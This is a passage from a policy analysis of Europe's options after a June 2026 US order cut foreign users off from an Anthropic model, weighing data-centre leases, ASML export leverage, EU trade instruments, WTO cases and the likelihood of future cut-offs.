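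Only the American government can promise not to issue an order, and it would probably insist on an exception for national security. A notice period might be easier to get, since BIS gave data centres 90 days under its November chip rule. With 30 days' notice, the Danish company, which needs 11 days to install a replacement, could switch without interrupting its service. Notice would not have helped on 12 June, because officials who believe a model is dangerous will not leave it running for another month. It would help if Washington restricted models for a less urgent reason, such as a change in trade policy.

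### Data centres

Under the second part of Röttger's plan, a developer that stopped serving European customers could lose computing power. Anthropic was so short of computing power that in March it tightened limits on paying users at busy times, according to AI Frontiers. A European data-centre owner could lease Anthropic 20,000 chips on condition that it kept serving European customers. If an order stopped Anthropic from doing so, the owner could end the lease and rent the chips to someone else. This threat is credible while chips are scarce, because the owner could easily find another tenant.

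The data centre's owner has to be European for this to work. If Amazon owns it, both Anthropic and its landlord are subject to American law, and a European government would need new legislation to interfere. Europe would also have to provide the electricity and take the risk that demand for chips has fallen by the time the lease ends.

American companies will be able to run 200,000 chips in Qatar under the November agreement, so a developer could move some of its work there from Europe. The more capacity Washington arranges in other friendly countries, the less losing a European lease would hurt a developer.

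### Machines and components

The Dutch government already licenses ASML's exports to China, and it could in theory refuse to license exports to factories that make American chips. Governments would have to choose to do this, because no existing rule links ASML's exports to American models. Other EU countries could likewise restrict exports of optics or lasers. AI Frontiers recommends that Europe act with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which also supply essential parts of the chip industry, because the four together would be much harder to replace.

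This threat would work slowly. Factories would keep their existing machines, so withholding new ones would reduce chip production only after a year or more. Refusing repairs would work faster, but it would frighten all of ASML's customers. ASML expects about 80 per cent of its 2026 sales, or some €35 billion, to come from outside China, and much of that would be at risk. European data centres would also run short of chips, since they buy the same Nvidia processors as American ones.

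Washington could respond in kind by banning exports of the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego for ASML's machines, which would stop production in the Netherlands. For now, European governments are using their influence to protect ASML. *The EU rallies behind the Dutch* (Gijs, Martuscelli and Verhelst, 2026) reported at the end of November that EU countries had backed the Netherlands against an American bill that could extend equipment controls to European companies.

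### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in 2023, lets the EU retaliate when another country restricts, or threatens to restrict, trade or investment to pressure the EU or a member state into changing its policy. The EU can impose tariffs, exclude companies from public contracts, restrict services and investment, or limit the protection of patents and copyrights.

The June directive would probably not have qualified, because Washington did not ask Europe to do anything. It cited national security and treated all foreigners alike. *Get over your X*, from the think tank ECFR, describes a hypothetical presidential order that allows the United States to cut off digital services to foreign users and cites European digital policies and taxes as a threat. If Washington then offered to restore access once the EU had dropped those policies, the EU would have a strong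 case. Lutnick has already hinted at a similar bargain, linking lower steel and aluminium tariffs to looser European digital rules, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council then decides whether there has been coercion, and a finding needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU then has to negotiate before it can retaliate. If the Commission had opened a case on 13 June, it could have taken until 13 October to finish its examination, more than three months after Fable 5 came back.

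The threat may still deter Washington from a long restriction if the EU is willing to carry it out. But European companies need many of the American services that the EU could restrict, so the EU would probably choose other targets and face retaliation against its own exports. Burwell and Propp warned in *Digital sovereignty* (January 2026) that the quarrel over technology rules could endanger a trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion. ECFR also expects an American backlash and advises Europeans to make concessions where they have to.

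### The Blocking Statute

The Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A European company that loses money because of a listed law can sue for damages, and European courts will not enforce foreign judgments based on one. The Commission could add the Export Control Reform Act to the list if neither the Parliament nor the Council objected.

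This would not restore access to a model. The statute applies to companies incorporated in the EU, so it could cover an American developer's Irish subsidiary but not the parent in California. If the parent controls the servers, the subsidiary can't restart the model even if European law requires it to.

European companies would bear most of the burden. If the statute had covered American export law, Bosch would have broken European law by applying for the American licences it needed to supply Huawei, unless the Commission had given it permission. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar conflict in 2021, after Telekom Deutschland had cut off an Iranian bank's telephone and internet lines. It held that European companies must follow the statute even when no American official has contacted them. But judges must also consider whether continuing a contract would harm the company disproportionately.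 A company with a large American business could therefore escape the ban on obeying American law, but perhaps only after years in court.

### A case at the World Trade Organization

The EU could also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules on goods forbid most export bans, so the EU could challenge an American ban on selling chips to Europe. But the rules on services, which probably cover API access, mostly require countries to admit foreign suppliers, and they don't clearly oblige the United States to let its own companies serve foreigners.

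Both sets of rules let a country take measures "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including emergencies in international relations. The American government has long maintained that only the country concerned can judge whether its measures qualify. But in 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels can check whether there is an emergency. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. Washington appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments.

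Even if the EU won, an American appeal could leave the ruling without effect. EU law has allowed the Commission to retaliate in that situation since 2021, but panels usually take more than a year. Winning could also be awkward, because the EU's proposed cloud act and the Dutch controls on ASML both depend on exceptions of this kind, so Europe has an interest in keeping them fairly broad.

### Build or negotiate?

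None of these instruments could have restored Fable 5 in June, which supports Rieck's view that Europe needs models of its own. He told journalists that American models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons", according to The Decoder. Kutyniok warned that Europe would have little influence over AI if it waited until others had built its structures.

Röttger doubts that Europe can build a rival to the best American models, and Mistral Large 4's general test scores support his view. Building one would also be very expensive. AI Frontiers pointed out in June that Meta would invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and that its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

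Kutyniok's comparison with Airbus suggests that European cooperation can work, but slowly. Airbus was founded in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. It is also subject to American export law because its planes contain American parts, and in 2018 Washington revoked the licences the company needed to sell aircraft to Iran. A European model trained on Nvidia chips would have a similar weakness, since Washington could make it harder to train the next one.

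Meyers (2026) would have Europe focus on technologies that the rest of the world can't do without. That would strengthen Röttger's trade threats, but only once Europe had developed them. AI Frontiers recommends that Europe build its own models while negotiating access to American ones. Building and negotiating are easier to combine if each serves a different need. A European model can be good enough for invoices and letters long before it matches Fable 5.2, and a company that has one loses less when it can no longer use an American model. For cyber defence, Europe will need the best American models for some years, and has to get access on whatever terms Washington will accept.

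## How likely is another cut-off?

People use the phrase "kill switch" for three events. The US government might withdraw a model it considers unsafe from Americans and foreigners alike. It might keep the most capable US models from most foreigners for as long as it thinks them dangerous. Or it might cut off an ally to make that ally change a policy. The June directive most resembled the first of these. There has been only one order since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which is too few to calculate a rate from, and nobody seems to have published a forecast for any of the three events.

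### A recall that also hits foreigners

Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, but then wrote an order about foreigners. *The Anthropic episode*, by the Grenoble law professor Théodore Christakis, gives the fullest explanation. He examined the other laws officials might have used that Friday and found none that would have worked as fast.

Export controls can restrict a foreigner's access to technology, but they give the government no obvious power over an American using an American model at home. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It also exempts informational materials, which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act lets the government make companies put defence orders first,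 but it is poorly suited to stopping a product. No agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent warning but "only had one regulatory tool it could use".

If Christakis and Smith are right, the order was not aimed at Europe, but the same thing could easily happen again. The government still has the same power, and the kind of problem that triggered the order is common. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every AI model will have vulnerabilities that need patching. A review before release doesn't rule out a recall either. A commentary from the think tank CEPA notes that American and British testers had both examined Fable 5, yet Anthropic had to disable it about a day after a company complained.

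Officials may be more careful next time. According to a *New York Times* report that Christakis cites, some of those involved came to see the document that caused the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Officials also had no test results of their own from the classified review that President Trump had ordered ten days earlier. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the review could not have started by 12 June. The review now exists, and Anthropic has promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, so officials will hear about more weaknesses, but earlier and with better evidence.

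American officials still lack a moderate response to AI models that may be dangerous. In July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States had neither a standard process for judging a frontier model's risks nor proportionate remedies for the problems it found. An official who is worried about a model but not certain it is dangerous has to choose between private pressure and an emergency order.

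### A lasting limit on the strongest models

A longer restriction would probably come from the government's review of new models. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes that review as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Companies seem to believe the threat. According to The Next Web (2026), industry representatives told Politico in June that they were afraid to press the White House for clearer rules because lobbying too hard might provoke export controls against them.

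So far the delays have been short. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was cleared for a broad launch 12 days after the first partners got access, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. Mythos has stayed restricted for much longer, but Anthropic had already limited it to selected organisations before the government intervened. These cases show that Washington can control the order in which customers get a model, but not that it intends to keep a finished commercial product from Europeans for years.

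A lasting ban based on nationality would also hurt the American laboratories. An article in Lawfare says that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban locks most of their engineers out of their own models. This conclusion overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the June directive did not cover. But losing even a fifth of its engineers would be a serious problem for a laboratory, and Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks after the directive. A list of approved organisations, like the one he used for Mythos 5 in late June, would do less damage in the United States and could last longer.

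Foreign competition makes any such limit less useful over time. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Chinese models are an alternative supply that American export controls cannot reach. A lasting limit would therefore probably cover only the newest models, and European companies would get each American model some months after the approved organisations. An accountant would hardly notice that delay, but it might matter to a bank's security team.

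### Pressure on allies

The best evidence that Washington might use technology exports to coerce Europe is a threat Trump published in August 2025, a few days after the EU and the United States issued their joint statement on trade. He objected to digital taxes and to laws on digital services and markets as discriminatory (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). Unless countries removed these measures, he said, he would impose tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*).

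The EU has kept its digital laws, but Trump has not carried out the export part of his threat against it. Companies in most of Europe can still buy American chips for their own use without a licence. He has, however, publicly named export restrictions as a way to change allies' laws. Nobody has produced a comparable statement linking the June directive to European policy.

Sanctions provide more evidence, because the United States has used them for years to make companies drop foreign customers. The French AI and Digital Council gives two examples. In October 2019 Adobe said it would close all accounts in Venezuela to comply with an order Trump had signed against Nicolás Maduro's government. Adobe gave its customers about three weeks to save their files, and by the end of the month it had an American licence to go on serving them. Any interruption was therefore brief, although the council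 describes a suspension that stopped people from opening PDF documents.

The council's other example is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The United States sanctioned him in August 2025, and ten months later the council wrote that he still had no access to American digital services. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft-hosted email earlier in 2025, after the United States sanctioned him over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) recounts that Microsoft told the British Parliament the court had done it. Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

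| Case | Target of the American order | Who lost a service | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela, 2019 | Maduro's government | Adobe's customers in Venezuela | Days at most |
| Karim Khan, 2025 | Khan | Khan, with the rest of the court at risk | Not known |
| Nicolas Guillou, from 2025 | Guillou | Guillou | At least ten months |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Every foreigner | Everyone, including Americans | 18 days |

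Like Anthropic, Adobe cut off more people than the government had targeted, because that was the safest way to comply. The ICC cases are much closer to deliberate pressure, since the United States was punishing officials for their work at the court, and both men are citizens of allied countries. But sanctions name people or organisations, while the June directive named no foreign target. The sanctions in the ICC cases also did not take a product away from the general public.

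The threat of a cut-off can be enough to close a business. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a small Swiss bank. Chavez reports that MBaer gave up a legal fight for its licence the next day and went into liquidation, and that the Treasury never finalised the measure. A European software company that depends on one American cloud provider might be just as vulnerable to proposed sanctions, although the Treasury would need a reason to target it.

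### Is the fear exaggerated?

Nick Reiners, writing for CEPA in October, called Europe's fears "overblown". He thought the White House had issued the order in a hasty reaction to a jailbreak, using the only tool available. He argued that it had less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies, if it wanted to, than telling its most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

Reiners' account of June is convincing, and Christakis' review of the alternatives supports it. Reiners' argument about coercion is weaker. American importers pay for tariffs, the obvious alternative, yet Trump has used them constantly. The cost to Anthropic did not prevent the June directive either. Reiners also writes that Washington reserves the right to "leverage its dominance when convenient", so he shares some of the European distrust he considers exaggerated.

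The French council saw the same order as a step towards the "practical normalisation" of cut-offs. It believed that Washington had deliberately targeted non-Americans, partly to keep Chinese laboratories from copying the models. That reading is hard to reconcile with the demand for a complete withdrawal. Three examples in seven years, under different laws and against very different people, are also too few to show a trend. Yet the council does not expect large or lasting cut-offs of office software and cloud hosting, so in practice it disagrees with Reiners mostly about frontier models.

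A statement by Emil Michael gives the council some support. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and he handles the government's relations with the laboratories. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that an interviewer asked him in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours, though a source close to Anthropic denies any refusal. He added that people could count on the administration "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

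The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, the original report of the interview, makes this sound like a firm plan. By Stan's account, Michael was answering a question and said the government would act quickly if there were a real problem. Even so, his answer makes it harder to dismiss the June cut-off as a mistake that officials would rather forget, because four months later Michael, one of the officials responsible for AI companies, was citing it as proof that the government would act.

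Michael was talking about American companies and did not threaten Europe. But if Washington restricts a model to discipline its developer, a Danish insurer that uses the model also loses access. This may be a greater risk for European customers than deliberate pressure on their governments, because they can do nothing to prevent a dispute between an American company and the Pentagon.

### What would raise or lower the risk

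The better a model is at hacking, the higher the risk of both a recall and a lasting limit, because a jailbreak could do more damage. That risk should fall once models with similar abilities are freely available, because switching the model off would no longer protect anyone.

A law could make recalls more orderly. Just before the June directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, developers can expect officials to suspend their flagship products with little notice.

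Chavez has suggested that the government should be able to cut off allies and trusted partners only for listed reasons, such as the theft of model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally have to name the law it was using, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. In an emergency it could move faster, but it would have to choose the narrowest measure that dealt with the danger. On 12 June, for example, officials might have told Anthropic to block every request about software security until it had a new filter. The Danish insurer could then have continued processing claims with Fable 5.

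If Congress passed a recall law, recalls might become more common, because officials who now hesitate over their doubtful legal authority would have a clear power to act. But they could apply that power to American and foreign customers alike, which would give American customers a reason to object to careless use.

Some bills could increase the risk. For example, the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would give BIS authority over remote access, which would weaken the best legal objection to another such order. A court could reduce the risk by accepting the argument in the Harvard Law Review that access to a model is not a release.

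Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down remotely. An opinion article in CyberScoop says this would reinforce European fears. The bill would change little for models that customers reach through an API, since Anthropic switched off two of them in less than five hours without such a law. It would change more for AI agents built into power grids or banks, which might otherwise keep running after a shutdown order.

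Any bill that has not become law by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. The Democrats won the November elections and may want to limit the president's discretion, but Trump could veto such a bill. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, predicts a "muddled path" for American technology controls. Its scenarios concern China and do not estimate the likelihood of a cut-off for Europe.

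A written assurance to allies would be quicker to give than a law would be to pass, but easier to break. Chavez notes that Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on the first day of his second term. A president could drop a promise to allies just as quickly and still have the power to cut them off, because that power comes from permanent laws. The promise could still have some effect. American officials have called their assurance of chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", so breaking it without a good reason would damage their credibility with other buyers.

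The United States gave a stronger assurance for GPS. In 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the signal for civilian users, and in 2007 it decided to build future satellites without the ability to degrade it. A later president can't quickly restore a function the satellites lack. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a copy of the weights on a European company's own machines.
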